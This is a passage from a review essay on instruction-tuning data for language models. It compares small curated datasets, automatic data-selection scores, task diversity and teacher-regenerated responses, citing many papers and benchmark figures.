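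Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, went further and used 817 problems. They argue that a few examples can draw out advanced reasoning if the model already has the relevant knowledge and the examples show in detail how to use it. They started with tens of millions of problems, dropped those a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, kept those that stronger reasoning models often failed, and balanced the topics. They collected solutions from people and several models, and selected correct ones that explained the hard steps and checked intermediate results.

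The student's score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues emphasise the comparison with 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, which lowered the same student's AIME score to 6.5%. This comparison is unfair because NuminaMath has ordinary worked solutions instead of long reasoning traces. An earlier OpenThoughts set of 114,000 examples with DeepSeek-R1's traces is a better comparison, and it gave 50.2% on AIME and 80.6% on MATH500.

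LIMO still scores higher than this baseline, but the baseline may be weak. On MATH500 the baseline scored barely above the untrained student, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 93.0% for another 32-billion-parameter model trained on 17,000 examples derived from R1. Scores from the two papers may not be comparable, though, since the untrained student got 16.5% on AIME in one and 26.7% in the other.

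It is also unclear how much the elaborate selection added. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues trained the student on 500 random problems from past AIME exams, with solutions from R1, and it scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, within two problems of the full method.

Some papers have tried to extend or explain these results. *LIMI* (2025) reports that training on 78 examples of agents at work beat training on a set of 10,000 by 53.7 points, but the two sets contain different kinds of data, so their sizes may not explain the difference. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions on a dataset's size and quality under which training on a selected part of it beats training on the whole. Its experiments are on image classification, so its explanation applies to language models by analogy.

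### Scoring examples automatically

Few teams can write or inspect every example, so much of the later work scores them automatically. An influential early method is DEITA, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* It combines difficulty, quality and distance from the examples already chosen:

1. Take 2,000 seed examples and have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time. Show ChatGPT all six versions together and ask for scores. When it scores examples separately, it gives most of them similar marks.
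2. Train a small model to predict these scores, which gives a complexity score $c$ for any instruction. Do the same with improved versions of the responses to get a quality score $q$.
3. Sort the pool by $s = c \times q$.
4. Go down the list, adding an example only if its cosine similarity to the nearest one already chosen is below 0.9. Stop at the desired size. (The paper calls this quantity a distance, but the rule only makes sense for a similarity.)

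LLaMA 13B scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades, after training on 6,000 examples chosen this way from a pool of 300,000. It scored 5.84 when the 6,000 were chosen at random, and 4.29 when trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples. With DEITA's selection, 3,000 examples were enough to match the full pool, and adding lower-ranked ones eventually reduced performance.

A weakness of difficulty scores is that an example can be hard for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues found that responses the model predicted worst were often just very short. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, instead measure how much an example helps the model with other examples. They start from instruction-following difficulty:

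$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A low IFD means that seeing the instruction $x$ makes the response $y$ much easier to predict. To score a candidate $a$, they find similar examples, group them into clusters, and take the most complex one from each as a probe. They then put $a$ in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how far the IFD of each probe falls:

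$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \frac{1 - \cos(a, b)}{2} \Big[ \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a, x_b) \Big]$$

$B$ is the set of probes, and the weight in front of the bracket is larger for probes less similar to $a$. Suppose $a$ lowers one probe's IFD from 0.80 to 0.70 at a cosine similarity of 0.6, and another's from 0.90 to 0.85 at a similarity of 0.2. The weights are 0.2 and 0.4, so each probe contributes 0.02, and the score is 0.02. Selection then proceeds from the highest score down, skipping near-duplicates, as in DEITA.

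Han and Huang used this to select 10% of two synthetic datasets. For both students and both datasets, an AI judge preferred the model trained on the 10% to one trained on the full set, by a wider margin than when DEITA selected the data. The models trained on the 10% also scored higher on most benchmarks. But on GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, both students scored about three points higher when trained on the full WizardLM dataset.

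They also found that the hardest 10% of examples and the most helpful 10% overlapped by 10% in one dataset and 14% in the other. Two random lists of that size would overlap by about 10%, so picking the hardest examples finds the most helpful ones little or no better than picking at random. This doesn't contradict *s1* or *LIMO*, because they call a problem difficult when other models fail to solve it, whereas difficulty here means that a response is hard to predict.

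An even simpler method, from *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), ignores difficulty. It divides the data into as many clusters as the number of examples wanted and takes one example from each. On a sample of 50,000 rows from Tülu 3, training on 5% chosen this way gave 62.6% on MMLU, against 62.2% for the whole sample. But a random 1% gave 60.9%, so this data barely affects MMLU scores. A small set was not enough for code, where the chosen 5% gave 31.8% on HumanEval and a chosen 25% gave 40.2%, against 45.9% for the whole sample.

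Selection scores also tend to do worse on pools of realistic size. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for choosing 10,000 examples from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. The average result for selection by IFD fell from 38.7 to 35.8 with the larger pool, while random selection got 40.7. The best method, RDS+, rose from 46.4 to 50.5. It uses the model's internal representations to find the training examples most similar to sample questions from the target task. Because it selects for relevance to a known test, it is less helpful to a developer who wants a general assistant.

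### Objections and a reply

Ye and colleagues accept that small sets work only when the starting model is already strong, as their hypothesis predicts. When they trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. They attribute the gap to the newer model's better pretraining data, but Alibaba had already post-trained both models, so earlier post-training may explain part of it. *LIMO* and *s1*, like the OpenThoughts3 ablations, started from a finished chat model. *LIMA* started from a base model, so it is a cleaner test of whether 1,000 examples can replace a large post-training set.

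Another objection is that judges can reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the other 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the other's 0.24%. The problem is not universal, since the judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts, but it is a good reason to distrust preference results wherever answers can be right or wrong. Results for *MIG* (2025), another selection method, fit this pattern. A model trained on 5% of the Tülu 3 pool beat one trained on the full pool by 4.59% on preference benchmarks but only roughly matched it on tests of knowledge.

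Both Llama copies were trained on 1,000 examples, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of size. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by training several models on growing datasets. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, consistent with the hypothesis, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 GSM8K examples. They also found that models could learn news from after their pretraining cutoff, and used it better if they had first been trained on multi-step questions. The reasoning result is a serious problem for the claim that a small set is enough. The news result is a weaker objection, because it involves only 100 events and the hypothesis is that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining, which allows for some later learning.

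Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by restating it. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

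The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights. Under the hypothesis, short programs that can use a pretrained model reach high scores on many tasks that would need very long programs without it. For example, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Their answer to Raghavendra and colleagues is that good performance can take little information even if the best possible performance takes a lot. They accept that the remaining points may take far more information, since a program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4% and much larger ones hardly improved on it.

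This is a reasonable defence of the idea that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but it weakens much of the practical claim, because developers usually want those remaining points. The restatement also sets no threshold for "short" or "high", which makes it hard to refute. A short program can also encode a large dataset, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress the training data, and text that the model already predicts well takes up very few bits.

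## The view that more tasks and more sources make better models

There are two main arguments for training on many tasks from many sources. The first is that variety teaches a model to follow instructions in general. A model trained on only a few tasks can learn each one separately, but with hundreds of tasks it becomes easier to learn to follow instructions, and that skill should carry over to new tasks. The second argument is that each source covers abilities the others miss. For example, competition mathematics won't teach a model when to decline a request, and Python problems won't teach it Slovene.

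### Testing models on unseen kinds of task

The evidence for a general skill begins with *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on 62 public datasets and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one cluster, they trained it only on the others. When they tested natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also left out the paraphrase datasets, which were too similar. FLAN outperformed GPT-3, a larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt.

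Wei and colleagues then held out three clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the rise. When the team removed the instructions and left only inputs and outputs, performance on held-out tasks fell substantially. This is good evidence that the model was learning to follow instructions, not just getting extra practice with language tasks.

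In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning gave little benefit on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing. It also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four held-out types of task, at about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and even a 3-billion-parameter version improved. They suggest that a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts explain the disagreement with FLAN.

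They also increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median score rose both times on all five datasets that were still held out. But all five test natural language inference, so the result covers only one type of task.

In both studies, adding tasks also meant adding new examples. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. With 88 contributors, they collected 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition. They trained models on up to 757 English tasks and tested them on 119 others, scoring answers by their overlap with a reference text. Performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. But adding examples beyond 64 per task, or about 48,000 across all 757 tasks, brought no further improvement. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 after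 training on 757 tasks, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter T5 after 128 tasks (48.4).

Google went further by training Flan-PaLM on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), the 540-billion-parameter version outperformed the same model without this training by 9.4% on average. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reports a large improvement with the first 282 tasks and only a small difference between 282 and 1,836.

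This could mean that a few hundred representative tasks are enough, a possibility that *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also raises. But the results would look much the same if each doubling of the number of tasks brought the same gain. Going from 8 tasks to 282 takes about five doublings, and going from 282 to 1,836 takes fewer than three, so the first increase would bring about two thirds of the total gain.

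In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) found this kind of curve when they trained smaller models on the same collection. Scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, kept rising up to the full set of tasks for all but the smallest model. On eight tasks included in every training run, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though less for larger models. Adding tasks therefore seems to improve performance on new tasks but somewhat reduce it on familiar ones. Longpre and colleagues also caution that many more tasks from a single source may add little.

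### What each source adds

To find out what each source contributes, Longpre and colleagues removed six groups of tasks from an equally weighted mixture, one at a time. Every removal lowered the MMLU score, but four of the six lowered it by half a point or less. The effects on other tests were more specific. Removing the examples that show their reasoning lowered the score on reasoning tests from 41.4 to 29.1, but MMLU fell only from 47.3 to 46.8, so a developer who looked only at MMLU might have dropped that source.

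The first Tülu study, by Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared whole datasets. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each of twelve datasets, and on a mixture of seven sources, four written by people and three with responses from OpenAI's models. These are some of the results:

| Training data | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Languages (TyDi QA) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Average of six tests |
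|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| CoT, worked reasoning | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca, synthetic | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT, shared chats | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
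| Mixture of seven sources | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

The sixth test, BBH, covers general reasoning. No dataset was best on every test, and five of the single datasets each beat the other single datasets on at least one. The mixture had the top score on only two of the six, but it had the highest average because it had no serious weakness.

The comparison doesn't control for dataset size, since the mixture had about 490,000 examples and ShareGPT had 169,000. The mixture's lead also nearly disappeared with the larger LLaMA 65B, where it averaged 56.7 against 56.3 for ShareGPT alone. That lead came entirely from TyDi QA, a test of question answering in 11 languages. On the other five tests, ShareGPT averaged 61.2 and the mixture 56.8. Training on ShareGPT alone cut the 65B model's TyDi QA score from 56.8 to 31.6, while the mixture kept it at 56.6, so the main benefit of more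 sources at that scale was to preserve an ability the model already had.

### Were the early tests too narrow?

Much of this evidence comes from tests quite unlike how people use assistants today. In the main tests of T0, Sanh and colleagues computed the probability the model assigned to each given option and counted the most probable one as its choice, so the model never had to write an answer. The models in *Super-NaturalInstructions* did write answers, but Wang, Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks lean towards short responses. Skill at such tasks may not help much with drafting a letter or fixing a program over several turns.

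The Tülu comparison suggests that this is a serious problem. Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score of any dataset, but GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of DaVinci003 only 3.2% of the time, against 70.5% for ShareGPT. ShareGPT's responses average more than eleven times the length of Flan V2's. Part of the gap may come from the judge, since win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. Human raters also sometimes disagreed with GPT-4. They found more acceptable answers from a 65B model trained only on the human-written sources, which include Flan V2, than from a 7B model trained on the full mixture, although GPT-4 gave the 7B model the higher win rate.

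*LIMIT* (2023) adds that training on traditional language tasks may mainly help with benchmarks built from similar tasks. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA's data did worse, especially on reading comprehension, than one trained on Instruct-v3, a set derived largely from reading comprehension datasets. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 5,000 examples from an earlier version of Instruct-v3 worked as well as that whole version. These results suggest that the kind of data mattered much more than the amount.

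This objection applies strongly to the old collections and to treating 1,836 tasks as a target. It applies less strongly to the finding that adding new tasks keeps helping after adding examples of old tasks stops helping, because *Super-NaturalInstructions* used the same format and test for both comparisons. The case for coverage also still holds, because the 13B model trained only on ShareGPT was weak in mathematics and in other languages, even though ShareGPT consists of real conversations and is much closer to present use.

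### Experiments with rewriting rules

An artificial task avoids the problem of benchmark formats and lets researchers count tasks exactly. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each input contains a string and a rule, and each rule is a separate instruction. The model must apply the rule to the first match in the string, so *an → ot* turns *banana* into *botana*.

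They fixed the training set at one million examples and varied the number of rules, $I$. Each rule then appeared in $S = 10^6 / I$ examples. They tested the models on rules that were not in the training set:

- With fewer than 300 rules, the models never generalised, although each rule had more than 3,000 examples.
- At around 400 rules, accuracy rose very sharply.
- With 1,000 rules or more, the models always generalised, even when each rule had only a handful of examples.

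Zhang and colleagues offer no theory of why the threshold exists. A plausible explanation is that a model can memorise a few hundred rules separately. More examples of those rules don't discourage memorisation, because a model that has memorised a rule already gets those examples right. Only a new rule produces an error that training can correct, and once there are too many rules to memorise, learning the general procedure is easier. A variant of the experiment is consistent with this explanation. In it, some training rules did not apply to their strings, and the right answer was then to copy the input. Models trained on few rules copied the input for every new rule.

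Having many rules was not enough without variety in their structure. In another test, all the training rules followed a strict pattern: repeated letters (*aaabbbccc*), repeated sequences (*abcabc*) or mirrored sequences (*abccbaabc*). Models trained on only one of these patterns had zero accuracy on less restricted rules, and combining the first two didn't help. Models trained on all three generalised, provided they had more than 500 rules. Training on one pattern resembles training on a huge synthetic dataset in which every prompt has the same structure.

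Dividing the data very unevenly among the rules did little harm when there were 10,000 rules or more. With 1,000, performance dropped steeply once the distribution became too uneven, presumably because the rarest rules hardly appeared and the effective number of rules fell below the threshold. So a mixture dominated by a few large sources can still be diverse enough if the rest of it is broad.

The threshold itself won't transfer to real assistants, because a pretrained model has already seen many instructions and some real tasks are more alike than others. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement, but that is still an artificial task. The results are evidence against repetition, which a small dataset can avoid, so they don't contradict *LIMA*, whose 1,000 examples have varied prompts.

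Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used real data in a follow-up, *Only-IF*. They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter code model on 18,000 programming examples and 2,000 general instructions, and it averaged 67.1 on programming tests, compared with 66.4 after training on 75,000 programming examples. The difference is too small to mean much, but matching the results of a training set almost four times as large is useful. When 5,000 of the 20,000 examples were general instructions, the score fell to 64.5, about the same as with none.

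The gap was wider for a general model, Mistral 7B. Training on 20,000 examples, half of them mathematics, code and logic problems and half general instructions, gave an overall average of 44.9, against 41.7 for training on 80,000 of the problems alone. The more varied set's advantage came entirely from instruction following, where it scored 43.9 against 24.7. The larger set did better on the remaining tests, which cover the skills that the problems practise, scoring 51.6 against 49.0.

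### How developers hold the view now

Developers of general assistants now try to cover many kinds of tasks in their training data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, lists SFT data for mathematics, code, science, tool use, software engineering, multi-turn dialogue, creative writing, role-playing, safety and several other areas. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on small models built to run on users' own devices, describes a mixture of 5.39 million examples from 67 sources, and one of 9.24 million from 79 sources for a larger model. The developers spread multilingual examples across most task categories instead of keeping them in a separate set, because they expect this to add diversity and help skills transfer between languages. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), on a smaller project to build a Slovene model, also describes a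 general training stage meant to cover many task types and topics.

Wei and colleagues wanted FLAN to handle kinds of task missing from its training data, whereas these later developers try to include every kind of task they expect from users, and so rely less on generalisation. Their reports are evidence of what developers believe, but they don't show that 67 sources work better than 20.

*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) tests part of this view by selecting examples according to how much information the subset covers. Its method beat earlier selection methods and still worked when it chose 500,000 examples from a pool of 3 million. This suggests that coverage remains useful at sizes where other selection criteria stop helping.

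Djuhera and colleagues tested whether two sources with different strengths work better together. They combined Tülu 3, which leans towards mathematics and code, with the more conversational SmolTalk, and kept high-quality examples from a range of tasks. The resulting dataset, TuluTalk, has 14% fewer examples than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk, yet models trained on it matched or beat those trained on either source on key benchmarks. This supports combining sources, but not the idea that a mixture has to keep growing. Because the team also selected for quality, it is unclear how much the combination itself contributed.

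## The view that the teacher's responses matter most

When two mixtures have different sources, different people or models usually wrote the responses too. In the first Tülu study, models trained on ShareGPT and Flan V2 gave very different results on open-ended requests. The two datasets have different prompts, but ShareGPT also contains full answers from ChatGPT, while Flan V2 mostly has very short ones. On the third view, much of the apparent effect of curation or variety comes from who wrote the responses.

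The first argument for this view is that the training loss is computed only on the response. Prompts also stay useful longer than responses. A question that someone asked a chatbot in 2023 is still realistic, but the answer is only as good as a 2023 model could make it. Mixing many sources also mixes styles of answer, from a volunteer's two lines to a long forum post. If one good teacher answers every prompt, the student sees complete answers in a consistent form, wherever the prompts came from. A developer can therefore improve an old dataset by paying for the computing time to generate new responses, without collecting new prompts.

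### How regeneration works

Regeneration keeps a dataset's prompts and replaces its responses. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, did this in a fairly simple form, and the Olmo team did it with more checks:

1. **Take the prompts.** Ma and colleagues started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations with 25 different models. They dropped toxic conversations and kept the first user message of each of the rest. Removing duplicates left 453,889 prompts.
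2. **Discard the old responses.**
3. **Sample new ones.** Ma and colleagues generated one response per prompt. The Olmo team generated up to 16 for each Python problem.
4. **Check them.** A program can run code against tests or check a stated constraint. For open-ended requests, a judge model can score the response.
5. **Deal with responses that ran too long.** The Olmo team regenerated truncated traces with a higher token limit. Ma and colleagues treated any response over 2,000 tokens as repetition and dropped it.
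6. **Remove the teacher's identity.** The Olmo team deleted examples that mention other developers, instead of editing them.

Different domains can use different teachers, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 in Olmo 3's reasoning mixture. The same prompts can also train a different kind of model when paired with different responses. *Olmo 3* describes replacing old responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, and removing the reasoning traces from the OpenThoughts3 science examples, to train the version of the model that answers without a trace.

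When the teacher answers each prompt several times, removing incorrect responses also makes the dataset easier, unless the developer limits how many responses it keeps per prompt. Suppose the teacher solves an easy problem in 90% of its attempts and a hard one in 10%. With 16 attempts at each, about 14 correct responses to the easy problem remain, but fewer than two to the hard one.

### From Self-Instruct to reasoning traces

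The earliest teacher-written datasets had synthetic prompts as well as synthetic responses. In Self-Instruct, from late 2022, GPT-3 wrote new instructions after seeing a few examples, answered them, and was then trained on the results. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) trained a smaller student on 52,002 examples from a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. UltraChat extended the idea to conversations, as *Self-Judge* (2024) notes. It contains about 1.5 million conversations, with GPT-3.5 writing both sides.

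For Orca, also from 2023, Microsoft took existing tasks and had OpenAI's models explain their answers step by step, which was closer to regeneration. OpenOrca, an open dataset built in the same way, has 4.2 million rows with responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

DeepSeek-R1 changed the practice again in January 2025, because developers could now collect long reasoning traces from a model they could run themselves. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Alpaca at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts3 at about 10 billion. The average row therefore grew from roughly 200 tokens to more than 8,000, and most of the work of building a dataset shifted from writing prompts to generating responses. When Guha and colleagues compared question sources for OpenThoughts3, they had DeepSeek-R1 answer every question, even when the source already included an answer. This made the comparison fairer, because differences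 between the original answers could not affect the ranking.

### Old and new responses to the same prompts

The obvious way to test this view is to train the same student on old and new responses to identical prompts, but few studies do this. Recent work more often compares new teachers with each other. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), for example, three teachers answered the same 1.89 million questions.

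The best direct comparison is by Ma and colleagues, who trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and scored it out of 10 on MT-Bench:

| Responses to the LMSYS prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| Original, picked at random where a prompt had several | 4.10 |
| Original, best available according to a judge model | 4.15 |
| New, from Gemma-2-27B | 6.40 |
| New, from Llama-3.1-405B | 6.82 |

The improvement of more than two points is far larger than the variation of about 0.1 between repeated evaluations. But regeneration replaced the responses of 25 models from mid-2023 with those of a single better model, so the improvement could come from higher quality, greater consistency, or both. Choosing the best original response to each prompt hardly helped, probably because most prompts had only one.

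In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open-weight models answer the prompts in WildChat. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 conversations. The benefit of more data tapered off fairly quickly with the original GPT responses, but the average over nine benchmarks kept rising with responses from three newer teachers. If this holds more widely, some experiments may show no benefit from more prompts only because the responses were poor.

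They also built a mixture from existing prompts, combining 246,750 WildChat conversations, answered by Qwen2.5-72B, with 99,800 practice questions for MMLU and 20,000 algebra problems. A model trained on it had a higher average score than one trained on Tülu 3's mixture, which is about two and a half times as large. This gives some support to the view that the teacher's responses matter most, although the two mixtures also differ in their prompts.

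An older result appears to show an even larger effect. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a win rate on AlpacaEval of 26.5% for the original Alpaca model and 77.0% for a model trained on a teacher's rewrite of the data. Using the student's own statistics to choose which rewrites to keep raised this to 79.6%. I would be cautious about these numbers.

The teacher rewrote both the instructions and the responses. The new model's answers were also three and a half times as long, and AI judges of that period tended to favor longer answers.

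The closest evidence for reasoning data comes from LIMO's two large baselines, one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and the other on ordinary worked solutions. Their AIME scores differ by more than 40 points. The two training sets also had different questions, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by the questions alone.

### Whether the responses have to be correct

If responses matter most, removing the wrong ones should help. Guha and colleagues tested this by generating 63,200 answers in each domain, applying a filter, and sampling 31,600 of the answers that survived. For mathematics, the filters they report in most detail gave these results:

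| Filter | Rows | Mathematics average | Average of all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 31,600 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Remove non-English answers | 31,600 | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Keep answers that a GPT model judged correct | 31,600 | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 31,600 | 64.5 | 38.0 |

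No filter beat training on every answer. None beat random selection either, which is the fairer baseline because the unfiltered set had twice as many rows. The best filter for code was a small classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's, and the best for science was keeping the longest answers. Training on every answer did about as well in both domains, so the team dropped the filtering step.

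A plausible explanation is that a wrong answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. The curated *s1* set, in which barely half of the answers were correct, also fits this explanation. The filter may also have removed the harder questions, for the reason given above, and the GPT judge presumably made mistakes, so the result is weaker evidence about filters that run a program. The Olmo team still tested its Python solutions, but it didn't publish a comparison with untested ones.

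### How much the prompts still matter

The source of the prompts still matters. Ma and colleagues also compared their human-written prompts with Magpie's synthetic prompts, using the same teacher and the same number of examples. With Llama-3.1-405B as the teacher and 49,052 examples, training on the human prompts gave a score of 6.20 on MT-Bench, and training on the synthetic ones gave 5.61. With Gemma-2-27B and 200,000 examples, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. These gaps are smaller than the gain from regeneration but still substantial. The comparison may slightly favor the human prompts, because Ma and colleagues picked the best-rated examples from a pool of over 450,000.

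The OpenThoughts3 experiments give a stronger counterexample. DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from 27 code sources, and the student's average score ranged from 21.6 with the worst source to 38.8 with the best. The gap between the best and worst of three teachers for code was about 15 points, so the choice of questions mattered roughly as much as the choice of teacher. The comparison is rough because 27 options tend to produce a wider range than three.

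The number of different prompts seems to matter less than which prompts they are. In the science experiments, after removing exact duplicates, Guha and colleagues compared two datasets with the same number of rows. One had a single answer to each of 31,600 questions, and the other had 16 answers to each of about 2,000. The smaller set of questions did at least as well, with an average score of 36.2 against 35.0 and standard errors of about half a point. This is good evidence for putting effort into responses, at least once a developer has found a good source.

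### Do students learn more than style?

The best-known objection to this view predates reasoning traces. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated the resulting models as competitive with ChatGPT. But on tasks that the training data did not heavily cover, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual accuracy, and human raters often missed the difference. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would do better to improve the base model.

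Feuer and Hegde found much the same with newer models. When they changed the teacher but kept the prompts fixed, the student's win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 13% to 41%. Scores stayed between 28% and 31% on GPQA, and between 3% and 6% on a hard mathematics test. Students also copied formatting closely. Across 80 replies, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama-3.3-70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Feuer and Hegde conclude that students readily inherit clarity, tone and completeness from general chat data, but gain knowledge and mathematical skill only from data curated for that purpose.

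Reasoning traces weaken the objection considerably. A short answer to a competition problem gives the result and few of the steps behind it, so a student model can learn little from it about solving other problems. A trace contains thousands of tokens of intermediate work, including failed attempts and checks. Each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it, and the student can use the same steps on new problems. A student trained on traces also writes far more before answering, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

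The Olmo team happened to test both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenThinker3-7B, which is the same model after training on OpenThoughts3. These are the scores in *Olmo 3*:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 6.3 | 57.2 |
| MATH | 71.0 | 94.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 34.5 | 68.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 35.6 | 47.6 |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 77.2 | 77.4 |
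| PopQA, often obscure facts | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| IFEval, exact instructions | 73.4 | 51.7 |

The 51-point rise on AIME is more than a change of style. Guha and colleagues held back AIME 2025 until the end, so the gain is not limited to tests that guided the choice of data. But the student gained almost nothing on MMLU and did worse on PopQA, so the old criticism still seems right about facts. A teacher's responses can show the student how to work through a problem, but they can't teach it facts they don't contain. The drop on IFEval fits the coverage argument, since OpenThoughts3 contains only mathematics, code and science.

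There also seems to be a limit to what a model can learn by imitation. When the Olmo team trained its finished SFT model further on traces from Qwen3-32B, performance fell, which the team took as a sign that the model was close to that limit. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is losing importance in post-training as developers scale up reinforcement learning, and that SFT used to supply a much larger share of the total improvement. The teacher can still matter, but the view applies only to the stages in which a teacher writes the responses.

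### Who the teachers are

The main teachers shifted from American to Chinese models in two years. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023* (2026) counts the rows in 27 widely used open post-training datasets. American models, mostly OpenAI's, generated 82% of the rows released in 2023. American and European models split the 2024 rows. Chinese models, led by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, generated 98% of the 2025 rows.

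The trend is clear, but the percentages are rough because one or two large releases make up most of each year's total, and a row can be anything from a one-line answer to a long trace. Without NVIDIA's Nemotron, the largest dataset of 2025, the share of that year's rows with Chinese teachers falls to 88%. Of the 11 datasets from 2025, 9 have Chinese teachers.

Access to reasoning traces explains much of the change. Developers can only train on traces they can see, and OpenAI hid the full traces of its first reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's traces were visible, and anyone could download, use and modify the model for free, as the news site Techzine points out. Developers still use closed models when they don't need traces. For example, Olmo 3's non-reasoning mixture includes responses from GPT-4.1.

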